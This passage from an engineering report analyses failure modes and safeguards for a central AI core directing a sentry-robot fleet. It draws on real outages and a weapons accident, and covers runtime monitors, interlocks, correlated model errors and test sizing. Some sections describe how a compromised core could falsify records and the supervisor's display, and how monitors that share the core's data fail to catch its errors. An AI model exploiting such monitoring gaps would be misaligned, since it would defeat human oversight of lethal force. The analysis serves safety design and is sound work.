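A false track is different because it may begin with only one robot. For example, at 2 a.m. a camera picks up warm air from a vent, and the core records a possible person behind the shed. Minutes later another robot detects the night cleaner nearby. The core wrongly matches the two detections, so her track now shows her hiding behind the shed. Each robot she passes receives the track with this false history, follows her and adds more sightings. By the end of the night, five robots have tracked her for hours, and she looks like a suspect to the supervisor.

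In Richard and colleagues' general account of this kind of spread, an error gains authority from each agent that relays it, and whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a system tracks ships at sea from one watch to the next. It hands over its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software.

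To catch the false track at the invented site, the core would have to record which sensor detected each item, when it did so, and what the core had only inferred. The supervisor could then see that no sensor had detected a person behind the shed. The core should also lower its confidence in the track if a working robot with a clear view of the shed detected nobody.

### A faulty update

A well-documented example of a faulty update involves ordinary computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, installs a program on its customers' computers to detect attacks and sends the program small files that describe new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, a defective file made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

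CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A new type of file had 21 fields, but the program on each machine supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July had a specific criterion in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

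Several layers of checking had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test used a file designed to match any value, so it also missed the fault. The validator, a program that checks each file before release, was written on the assumption that the machines would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification process had tested the program with the files that existed at the time, but later files counted as configuration data and reached customers without a change to the certified code.

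Few have disputed CrowdStrike's account of the cause, though the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 alleged that attackers could have exploited the bug. The Stack reported that CrowdStrike rebutted this. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online. CrowdStrike then began releasing such files in stages, starting with a few machines.

In a sentry system with one core, a fault would spread in much the same way, and a checker could also share the error it is meant to catch. The symptoms would probably be much less obvious than the computer crashes, which everybody noticed. Twelve robots with a slightly worse recognition model would carry on patrolling, and the supervisor might see only a message that the update had succeeded.

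The supervisor is more likely to notice a faulty update if it causes false alarms than if it makes the core miss intruders. The site normally has one false alarm every two days. If an update makes false alarms ten times as common, the supervisor gets five a day and should become suspicious almost at once. If an update instead cuts the detection of intruders from 99% to 50%, and one intruder comes every 30 days, the core misses about one every two months, and a missed intruder sets off no alarm. Engineers can find that fault much sooner by replaying stored encounters, with known answers, through the new version before they install it.

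### Delayed or lost communication

Driverless taxis are the nearest civilian comparison to a robot fleet that loses its core. Taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop on the roads of Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quotes a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 vehicles. Police reported no injuries, but some cars ran into the stationary taxis from behind. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger said he sat for nearly two hours on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides and his calls for help kept cutting off.

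The cause is uncertain. Police gave only "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. A July commentary on the technology site of the Chinese media group Phoenix, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a break in communication between the cars and the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk" rule that stopped the cars where they were. An August report on the same site, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), instead blames a fault in the cloud system. Neither cites an official finding. The difference matters to engineers because a second network link might have helped if the connection failed, but not if the platform did.

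Similar stoppages had happened before. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, which summarises a report by Wired, describes at least four occasions in 2022 when cars from the American company Cruise lost contact with its servers. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on one of those days.

At the invented site, the robots would enter their safe state after losing the core, and the supervisor would ideally see twelve warnings, but these might not appear. Passengers in Wuhan said the app still showed their trips as normal, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet. A display that keeps showing the last good picture would mislead the supervisor in the same way. A picture that is eight seconds old looks current, but a driver walking at a normal pace is now 11 metres from where it shows him. Time stamps on every picture would reveal the delay, and a short signal sent by each robot every second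 would reveal a lost link as soon as the signal stopped.

Communication can also fail because too many robots need a person at once. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's self-driving cars stalled in parts of the city, as Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025) reported. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked at the same time that a backlog formed, and some added to the traffic jams while they waited. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

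No car had to break down for this to happen, so it is a good example of a hazard STPA is designed to find, a command that arrives too late. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a low-risk condition while it waits for remote help from one that just pauses. He wants the industry's definition of the low-risk condition to include a minimum standard. A sentry supervisor could face the same overload in fog. If all twelve robots request confirmation at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last robot waits six minutes.

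These stoppages are a closer comparison for a sentry system failure than the CrowdStrike crash, because they involved mobile machines, remote help and strangers nearby. However, the taxis carry their own recognition software, so they depend less on a central system than the site's robots would. A stopped taxi is also a danger on a fast road, whereas a stopped sentry robot usually endangers nobody directly but leaves part of the site unguarded. After the Wuhan stoppage, a draft mandatory Chinese standard required a car's own system to cope when remote help fails.

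### Unauthorised access

Somebody who gains control of the core could in principle change what it records, displays or commands. The robots would treat the commands as genuine, and the supervisor might see nothing unusual because the core also controls the display. Evidence of the intrusion would therefore have to come from outside the core. If each robot keeps its own record of the commands it received, an independent program can compare these records with the supervisor's approvals, and a command with no matching approval is a reason to stop everything.

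The fault tree's calculation also doesn't hold for deliberate attacks. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/200 is valid if the two safeguards fail independently, but an attacker can target both and choose when to do it. Engineers should still include a branch for unauthorised access, though they can't justify a low probability for it the way they can for a worn relay.

### How often all twelve robots fail together

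For accidental failures, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It splits each machine's failure rate into an independent part and a part that comes from causes it shares with the others. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every machine at once:

rate of common-cause failure = β × failure rate of one machine

Assume that each robot fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, and that 10% of failures are shared. The shared rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour. Now add a core that also fails at 1 in 10,000 per hour, and without which no robot can work:

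| Event | Rate per hour | On average, once in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 12 robots fails by itself | about 1 in 930 | 39 days |
| All 12 fail from a shared cause | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| The core fails and disables all 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |

If failures were independent and every repair took a day, all twelve robots would almost never be down together. When β, the share of failures with a common cause, is 10%, common causes account for practically every total failure among robots without a core. Adding the core makes total failure ten times as frequent. To keep total failure as rare as it was without the core, the core's failure rate would have to be a tenth of a robot's. A second, identical core might achieve that for hardware faults if 10% of those were shared too. It would do little against software faults, because both cores would run the same software and β would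 be close to 100%.

A total failure of the core rarely coincides with an intrusion. If the core takes four hours to repair, and intruders still come at random once every 30 days on average, an intruder arrives during only about 1 outage in 180, or once in roughly 200 years. This estimate does not hold if the intruder caused the outage or waited for it. It also leaves out the more dangerous failure, in which the core keeps running but mislabels people.

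β is usually estimated by judgement. The IEC 61508 standard has a checklist for estimating it from how well the designers have separated the machines. At 1%, the twelve robots would fail together once in 114 years instead of once in 11, so readers of an assurance case should check how β was estimated before relying on such a figure.

### The South African gun accident of 2007

Machines can share defects that don't come from a computer. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a computerised twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of control and killed nine soldiers. The MountainRunner blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* discussed the suspicion that a software glitch was responsible, and quoted a critic who suspected shortcuts in the gun's upgrades.

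Early accounts were unreliable. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described hundreds of shells and a five-gun position. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the defence minister told parliament four days after the accident that eight guns had stood in a line and that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, as saying it was "not a robot gone out of control". He suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret.

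In January 2008 a military board of inquiry also found a mechanical cause, but a different one. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. He also quotes Richard Young, a defence-computing expert who was sure there had been negligence. Young said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have kept the gun within a set arc and disconnected its power. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the broken connection could explain why the gun swung, while missing end-stops could explain why it kept swinging towards people.

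According to the same article, a pin had already failed on a similar weapon in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Army Technology later reported that an inspection found broken spring pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. This common-cause failure was patchier than the beta-factor model assumes, since 38 guns had no broken pin. The army nevertheless stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. After the Wuhan stoppage, Apollo Go similarly suspended its service in the city for about four months, and China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated cars to Apollo Go's competitors as well, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported. A suspected shared fault can therefore keep a whole fleet out of service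 for far longer than the fault itself does.

The Lohatla accident is mainly evidence for the fault-tree branch in which a weapon moves or fires without any command. It is weak evidence about central AI systems, because one gun failed and the official finding cleared its software. Improving the core or the supervisor's screen would not have protected the soldiers beside that gun.

### What the site gains from a core

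The main benefit of centralisation is that the core can check one robot's sensors against another's. Suppose each of three robots misclassifies a person 1 time in 100, and the core accepts the majority classification. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 encounters. If all three robots share 10% of their errors, the majority is wrong about once in 800. That is still eight times better than a single robot, but no vote among these robots could correct most of the remaining errors. The core can also detect that one camera regularly disagrees with its neighbours and send somebody to clean the lens.

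The other large benefit of a shared core is that one update can repair the whole fleet. Within days of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo was sending all its cars an update with more information about power cuts, so even a car that had been parked that evening could benefit from what happened to the others. Updates can also spread new faults, as CrowdStrike's customers found, but that is a reason to test them and release them in stages rather than to leave known faults in place.

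For unarmed robots, the benefits of a core can easily outweigh the risk. Better classification spares harmless people false alarms every week, while a total failure about once a year means guards must patrol the fence themselves for a few hours. The risk is much harder to accept for armed robots, because a single wrong label could lead to a death. Almost all of the benefit remains if the core combines data and reports what it finds, but its own judgement cannot satisfy the last safeguard before a shot.

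## Limiting what a faulty core can do

Runtime assurance is a general method for building a safeguard that doesn't depend on the core's judgement. Engineers assume that nobody can prove a complex controller correct, so they put a simpler device between it and the motors. The device checks the system as it runs and takes over from the controller if the system comes too close to a limit.

### A simple check on a complex controller

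For a robot that patrols the fence at the invented site, runtime assurance might work like this:

1. The core proposes an action, such as driving along the fence at two metres per second.
2. A monitor compares that action, and the robot's measured position and speed, with fixed limits.
3. If everything is within the limits, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If something is not, the switch disconnects the core and connects a fallback, perhaps a short program that can only brake.
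5. The core gets control back once the robot is well inside the limits again, or once a person permits it.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. If the robot needs two metres to stop, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at least two metres before the edge of the permitted area. But a monitor that is set too conservatively will keep interrupting a core that is working correctly.

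This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and credit the computer scientist Lui Sha with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity". Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on dangerous equipment (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

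*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares other ways to restrain a controller. A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as possible, but it may have to solve a hard optimisation problem many times a second, and it can turn on and off rapidly near a limit. Blending mixes the commands of the two controllers and gives the fallback more weight as the danger grows, but the two commands can cancel each other out. Both methods suit steering and speed, but a switch between controllers is the practical choice for the use of force because a robot can't partly fire a weapon.

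The most developed standard for runtime assurance is ASTM's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It mainly concerns unmanned aircraft and does not cover sentry robots, but its structure carries over well to them. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on this edition, describe four trusted parts: the monitor, the switch, one or more fallbacks, and an input manager that checks doubtful data before the monitor uses it. All four must meet the assurance level required for the complex controller's function, even though the controller itself does not.

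The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the complex controller's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe in every situation where the controller will operate. If either is missing, the designers have to build it or forbid operation in that situation. Suppose the monitor at the invented site measures distances with a camera. It can't do so in thick fog, so the robots would have to stay still in fog until somebody added a sensor that works there. ASTM allows a person to act as the fallback, but a person can do that only if there is time to react.

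ASTM lists faster updates among the benefits, since engineers can change the complex controller with less new certification work. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the same benefit, which comes from applying the safety case to the gate and not to the AI behind it, but warns that a widely used certification pattern breaks this separation. At the guard site, an interlock's certificate might remain valid after an update to the core, but if the update made the core's errors ten times as common, about ten times as many wrongful shots would get past the interlock.

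### Tests on real robots

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. In each, a learned controller and a safety program ran in separate, isolated sections of the same computer chip. In their general design, the safety section handles the sensors and motors, so the learned controller can only propose actions. The rover's monitor enforced limits on its speed, its position and its distance from obstacles. In both machines, the fallback handled unsafe behaviour by the learned controller. However, a fault in the chip's power supply could stop both sections. The team used a single chip because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption. A fixed sentry robot can accommodate a second computer much more easily than a small rover can.

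The experiment by Jäger and colleagues shows how much a monitor depends on an accurate model of the machine. Their wheeled robot had to stay within one metre of a path, like a pavement delivery robot. In simulation, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor checked one control step (a twentieth of a second) ahead and switched to a proven fallback before the robot reached a position from which the fallback could not recover. In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres from the path.

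That simulation used the same equations of motion as the safety proof. With the one-step check, the physical robot strayed as far as 11.44 metres from the path. When the monitor checked half a second ahead, 3 of 129 interventions still ended outside the limit. When it checked three-quarters of a second ahead, the robot stayed within 69 centimetres of the path in all 70 interventions.

The team then set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead and gave control to a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 41 centimetres, and the fallback took over briefly about once a run. In the tests on circular tracks, the check took at most about 4 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

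This is good evidence both that a small program can restrain a learned one and that a proof about a simplified machine needs a test on the real one. It is less useful for estimating failure rates. Even if the 70 interventions were independent trials, 70 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row. The result may also not carry over to sentry robots, because distance from a path is easy to measure, while no sensor measures whether a man at the fence is harmless.

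### Interlocks on area, movement and authority

An interlock is a simple case of runtime assurance in which the fallback is usually to do nothing. The invented site could use three:

| Interlock | What it checks | Error by the core that it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the robot is and which way it faces | Directing force towards the public road | Force against a harmless person inside the permitted area |
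| Movement | Speed and distance to the nearest object | Driving into a cleaner | A robot that halts across a fire exit |
| Authority | A recent approval for this robot and this person | A command that nobody approved | An approval the supervisor gave by mistake |

End-stops, which the gun at Lohatla lacked, would have been a mechanical interlock on the area it could fire into. American policy has also moved towards limits on area. The Pentagon's directive used to limit only how long an engagement could last, and the 2023 edition added a limit on where it could take place (Scharre, 2023).

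An interlock needs its own power supply. Designers can make permission to fire require power, so that a flat battery blocks the weapon. The interlock should also have its own sensors. If an area interlock takes the robot's position from the core's map, and an error shifts that map by ten metres, the core could direct force at someone on the public road and the interlock would allow it, because the map shows that person inside the permitted area. A position sensor that the core can't alter would prevent this. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) likewise specifies trusted inputs for monitors.

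The Department of Defense's directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. A stop button that sends its signal through the core may fail when the core is faulty, so the supervisor needs a separate connection to each robot.

### When the core goes silent

Each robot also needs a timer that detects the loss of the core. Suppose the core sends every robot a signal once a second, and a robot enters its safe state after three seconds without one. A person walks about four metres in that time. A shorter timer would take robots out of service whenever the radio briefly dropped out, and a longer one would let them keep following old orders.

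The timer has to run on the robot's own clock. The signal has to show that the core is working, because one part of the core could keep sending signals while its recognition program was frozen. The designers could include in each signal the time of the last picture the core processed. But a timer can only detect missing or late signals, so it would not catch a core that labels every driver a threat and sends all its signals on time.

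The designers also need a rule for when contact returns. Nagarajan and colleagues mention the danger of switching rapidly between the complex controller and the fallback, which could easily happen to a robot at the edge of radio range. An unarmed robot could resume work after, say, 30 seconds of steady contact. An armed one would be safer if the supervisor had to look at a current picture and restore the robot's authority by hand.

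### Why people disagree about the safe state

The mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe can fly back and land when it loses its signal, because stopping an inspection does little harm. An armed robot at a guard post has no equally harmless option. If it holds fire, the people behind the fence may be undefended. If it keeps operating without the supervisor, the site is again exposed to the errors the supervisor was supposed to catch.

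The Department of Defense's 2012 edition of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed. It left room for them to continue against a target an operator had already selected. This is reasonable for a missile on its way to a ship, but risky for a robot at the fence, because the core might have swapped the intruder's track with a delivery driver's just before the link failed. At the invented site, an operator's approval of a target should expire as soon as communications fail.

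The best argument for letting robots act alone is that an enemy could otherwise disarm the post without fighting, by cutting the link so that every robot holds fire. But the robots can't distinguish sabotage from a broken router, which is far more common at a site like this one.

Under the earlier assumptions, the core fails about once in 1.1 years and takes four hours to repair, and the robots meet about 83 harmless people during the repair. A robot without the core would misclassify 1 person in 100, and nobody could give approvals. If the remaining interlocks still stopped 99 of every 100 wrongful shots, the robots would wrongly use force during an outage about once in 140 years. An intruder would arrive during an accidental outage only about once in 200 years, so even with very good interlocks, the robots would harm innocent people more often than they met an intruder. If the interlocks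 stopped only half the wrongful shots, the robots would wrongly use force during an outage once every two or three years.

During an outage, holding fire is clearly the better choice for robots at a compound with 500 harmless encounters a day. They can keep watching, sound an alarm and light up the fence while guards take over. The owner then has to keep enough guards nearby, which uses up some of the money the robots were supposed to save. The case for holding fire could be weaker on a closed military line, where almost no harmless people pass and an attacker may well time an assault for an outage. Much of the dispute comes from people having such different places in mind.

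The choice is much easier for unarmed robots. If they keep working with their own recognition programs, the same four-hour outage produces about one false alarm, which sends a guard to the fence unnecessarily. However, a heavy robot that has lost its map should still slow down or stop, preferably where it doesn't block a gate.

### What three layers of protection achieve

Suppose the interlock is slightly worse than the one in the earlier fault tree, and misses 1 wrongful shot in 100 instead of 1 in 200. The core's error rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the supervisor's 1 in 100. If the three fail independently, the site can expect:

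182,500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = about 0.018 wrongful uses of force a year, or one in about 55 years

That misses the target of one in 100 years, though not by much. Now suppose the interlock uses the core's own data, and for that reason fails half the time when the core is wrong:

182,500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = about 0.9 wrongful uses of force a year

The second interlock may be as well made as the first. Its manufacturer could test it on a bench with correct data and find no faults, even though it performs 50 times worse at the site.

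The "misses 1 in 100" figure also depends on where people walk. An area interlock usually lets a wrongful shot through because a harmless person is standing where the rule allows force, and only rarely because a part has broken. If the core's errors are spread evenly over all encounters, the interlock's failure rate is roughly the share of harmless people who enter the permitted area. At 1 in 100, that is five of the 500 encounters a day. If the owner opens a new path and the number rises to 50 a day, the estimate changes from one wrongful use of force in 55 years to one in about five and a half years, with no change to the robots, the core or the interlock. The assurance case therefore has to record where people walk, and somebody has to check that the record stays accurate.

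A second interlock would help a great deal if it were different from the first. If it failed 1 time in 100, independently of the first, the estimate would become one wrongful use of force in about 5,500 years. If one in ten of the first interlock's failures also defeated the second, the estimate would be about 550 years. That is still comfortably within the target, so a second interlock is worth adding even if it is only partly independent.

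### Separately written programs that fail together

Designers might hope to get independence by having different people write versions of a program and using the answer most versions give. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested this in an experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. In a task resembling a sentry's, each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

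Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Based on the paper's test statistic, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests with two or more failures.

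Students at both universities had made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard, not because they had copied from each other. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, several remembered that the angle at one point could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper showed that engineers can't multiply the failure rates of individual versions to get the failure rate of the combined system. It did not conclude that the method never works, and it acknowledged that the experiment covered one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli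 added that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently in extremely reliable systems, because shared failures would be too rare for testers to observe enough of them.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, so whether using several versions improves reliability is a practical question again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than versions written by 27 different students.

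The same doubt applies to using several AI models as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying the two best models on the market may therefore not provide much independence.

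Later results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

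These studies tested language models on written questions, so their figures can't be used directly to calculate error rates for cameras at a fence. Kim and colleagues' 60% is especially easy to misuse because it measures how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. With only two labels, "harmless" and "threat", two wrong models always agree. The site's owner needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If each model alone makes 1 error in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million encounters. With a tenfold excess like the one in the 1986 experiment, both would be wrong once in 100,000, which is still a large improvement on one model. If the second model fails half the time when the first does, both would be wrong once in 2,000, which is only half the error rate of one model.

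Engineers could replay the core's false hostile classifications, about 180 a year, through the second model to measure how often it makes the same mistake. The two models' errors would be more likely to be independent if the second used a different sensor as well as different software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues generally for using different algorithms or types of sensing rather than copies of one program. A radar would not mistake a wet umbrella for a rifle in the way a camera does, although it might have trouble telling a child from a large dog.

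Instead of taking a majority vote, a system can default to the safe action when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An armed site could adopt a similar rule and forbid force whenever any model labels the person harmless. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although the majority often outvoted it. The rule would also leave more intruders unopposed. If each of two models wrongly clears 1 intruder in 100, and either can block force, up to 2 in 100 will go unopposed. That seems a good trade-off when most of the people at the fence are harmless.

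### A permitted action against the wrong person

Suppose a driver looking for a toilet at night gets lost and walks into the area where the rules allow force. The core labels him a threat, and the supervisor looks at a dark picture and approves the shot. Every interlock allows the shot because the robot is in the right place, the approval is recent and the link is working. The robot kills a harmless man, and the records show that the system obeyed all its limits.

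Runtime assurance is weak here because it works best on things that a simple device can measure, such as position, speed and time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most research on runtime filters has dealt with dangers such as collisions. Its own framework also checks whether a command would still let a vehicle complete its mission and keep out of restricted areas, but even that check can pass a command aimed at the wrong person. Designers can't just add the missing check because, as *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* explains, a monitor that has to make decisions under uncertainty may need machine learning itself, and is then at least as hard to assure as the function it monitors.

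Designers can use safety checks that are easier than identifying people. They can fence off the area where force is allowed, so that hardly anyone enters it by accident, and they can give staff badges and forbid force near any badge. These measures would protect cleaners very well, and regular drivers too if they have badges. They do much less for a lost hiker, or for a child who has climbed the fence after a ball, because neither has a badge or knows where the area begins. If the robots are armed, the safety of such people depends on whether the core recognises them correctly and on what the supervisor can see in the picture.

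## Testing whether the system recognises people correctly

The central AI system has to make several judgements about a person at the fence, and it can be good at one and bad at another, so testers need a separate result for each.

| Judgement | How testers know the right answer | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is anybody there? | They can see it in the picture | The core misses a man lying in long grass |
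| Is this an authorised person? | They check the site's list | The core rejects a cleaner with a new haircut, or accepts a stranger who has her badge |
| Is this person hostile? | They gave a volunteer that role | The core takes a surveyor's tripod for a weapon |
| Is this person injured? | They gave a volunteer that role | The core takes a collapsed driver for an intruder lying in wait |
| Is this person surrendering? | They gave a volunteer that role | The core takes a raised hand for the start of a throw |

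Accuracy in detecting people is no evidence of accuracy in judging whether they are hostile. A perfect person detector outputs "person" both when an intruder points a gun at the gate and when he drops it and raises his hands, so its output can't be used to tell a threat from a surrender. Hostility also depends on what the person intends, which, unlike his presence, may not be visible in the picture. A man running at the gate may be attacking it or running away from someone behind him.

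Surrenders, like intruders, are too rare to have much effect on overall accuracy. If one in ten of the site's intruders surrenders, the core will see about one surrender a year, and getting every one wrong would lower its overall accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Yet the laws of war forbid attacking anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

Even a system that detects people well in one posture may miss them in another. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) tested ten detection programs for rescue robots. All the programs used a laser scanner, and most also used a colour camera, a thermal camera or both. Each program was trained twice, once on all the data and once without any examples of people lying down. Without those examples, no program scored above 0.3 out of 100 on people lying down. The best program's overall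 score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, so an engineer who looked at that score alone would hardly have noticed the problem. Even with the full training data, the best score for people lying down was 23.8, compared with 71.0 for people walking.

This matters for injured people, who often lie on the ground, and for anyone who lies down to surrender. But the experiment measured only whether the programs found a person, not whether they could tell an injured person from one who was hiding.

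Testers have to stage surrender in many forms to check that the core recognises it. Some volunteers should raise both hands, and others should kneel, lie down or call out in a foreign language. Some should be able to raise only one arm. Others should do harmless things that look similar, such as waving to a colleague. Testers should also time how long the core takes to change its label, because a correct label has to arrive before the robot fires. The core also needs an "unsure" label, which an armed robot should treat as a reason not to fire. Testers have to count how often the core uses this label, because it could avoid all mistakes by labelling everybody "unsure", which would make it useless.

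### Designing the test

The owner first states the operating conditions. For the invented site, these might cover people of any age, on foot, 2 to 80 metres from a robot, at any hour, in clear weather, rain, fog or snow. If the owner leaves out snow, the testers don't need to spend a winter testing in it, but the owner must then stop relying on the robots whenever it snows.

The testers then divide the operating conditions into test conditions that they can stage. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three distances and four postures give 144 combinations, even without varying clothing. The testers cannot test all of these equally thoroughly. A sensible plan concentrates on the combinations that are common at the site and those where mistakes are most likely, and states how little the rest were tested.

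The volunteers have to look and behave like the site's visitors. Testers would learn little about how well the system recognises a courier pushing a trolley, a child, or a man arguing with the recorded voice if they used only fit young soldiers who walk steadily past the camera. It makes sense to include more wheelchair users than the site normally gets, because otherwise there may be too few to reveal a problem. The testers then have to weight each group by its real share of visitors when they calculate the overall error rate. They should also keep the test encounters away from the people who train the core, who might otherwise improve its performance only on those encounters.

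Everyone has to agree on the pass criteria before the test, because people who have already seen the results will be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets. The criteria have to cover both missed people and false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the core report only high-confidence detections, but it will then miss more people. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off for a widely used detector on pictures of traffic. With a threshold that limited misses to 20% on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Getting back to 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. These figures cover vehicles as well as people, but they show how a system could pass a test that measured only misses and still be useless to a supervisor.

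Taylor and colleagues propose that users choose how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, a number called λ. The system then reports an object if the probability that it is real is at least 1/(1 + λ). The same rule could apply to intruders. If an owner of unarmed robots would accept 20 false alarms to avoid missing one intruder, the core should raise the alarm when the probability of an intruder is at least 1/21, or about 5%. For armed robots, if shooting a harmless person is 100 times worse than missing an intruder, λ is 0.01, and the core should not recommend force unless that probability is at least 99%. The armed and unarmed versions therefore need separate tests, even if they use the same recognition program.

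The test report needs to give results for each condition as well as overall. For example, the core might wrongly classify someone as hostile in 1 of every 5,000 encounters in most conditions but in 1 of every 100 on rainy nights. If 2% of encounters happen on rainy nights, its overall rate is about 1 in 2,500, which is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but its rate on rainy nights is ten times that limit. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) likewise calls for assurance to cover changing conditions and not just accuracy on a fixed test.

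### How many trials are enough

Suppose the core makes an error in a fraction p of encounters. The chance that it gets one encounter right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent encounters right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the number of trials at which a run without errors would have only a 5% chance of happening by luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

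Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The formula gives these results:

| Error rate the test should rule out | Trials needed without an error | Time for the site to have that many encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 16 years |
| 1 in 18.25 million (the site's target) | about 55 million | 300 years |

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below a small limit, the system must complete a set number of trials without an error, roughly three divided by the limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 2,995 trials. The 95% means that if the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the system would get through all 2,995 trials without an error at most 5% of the time.

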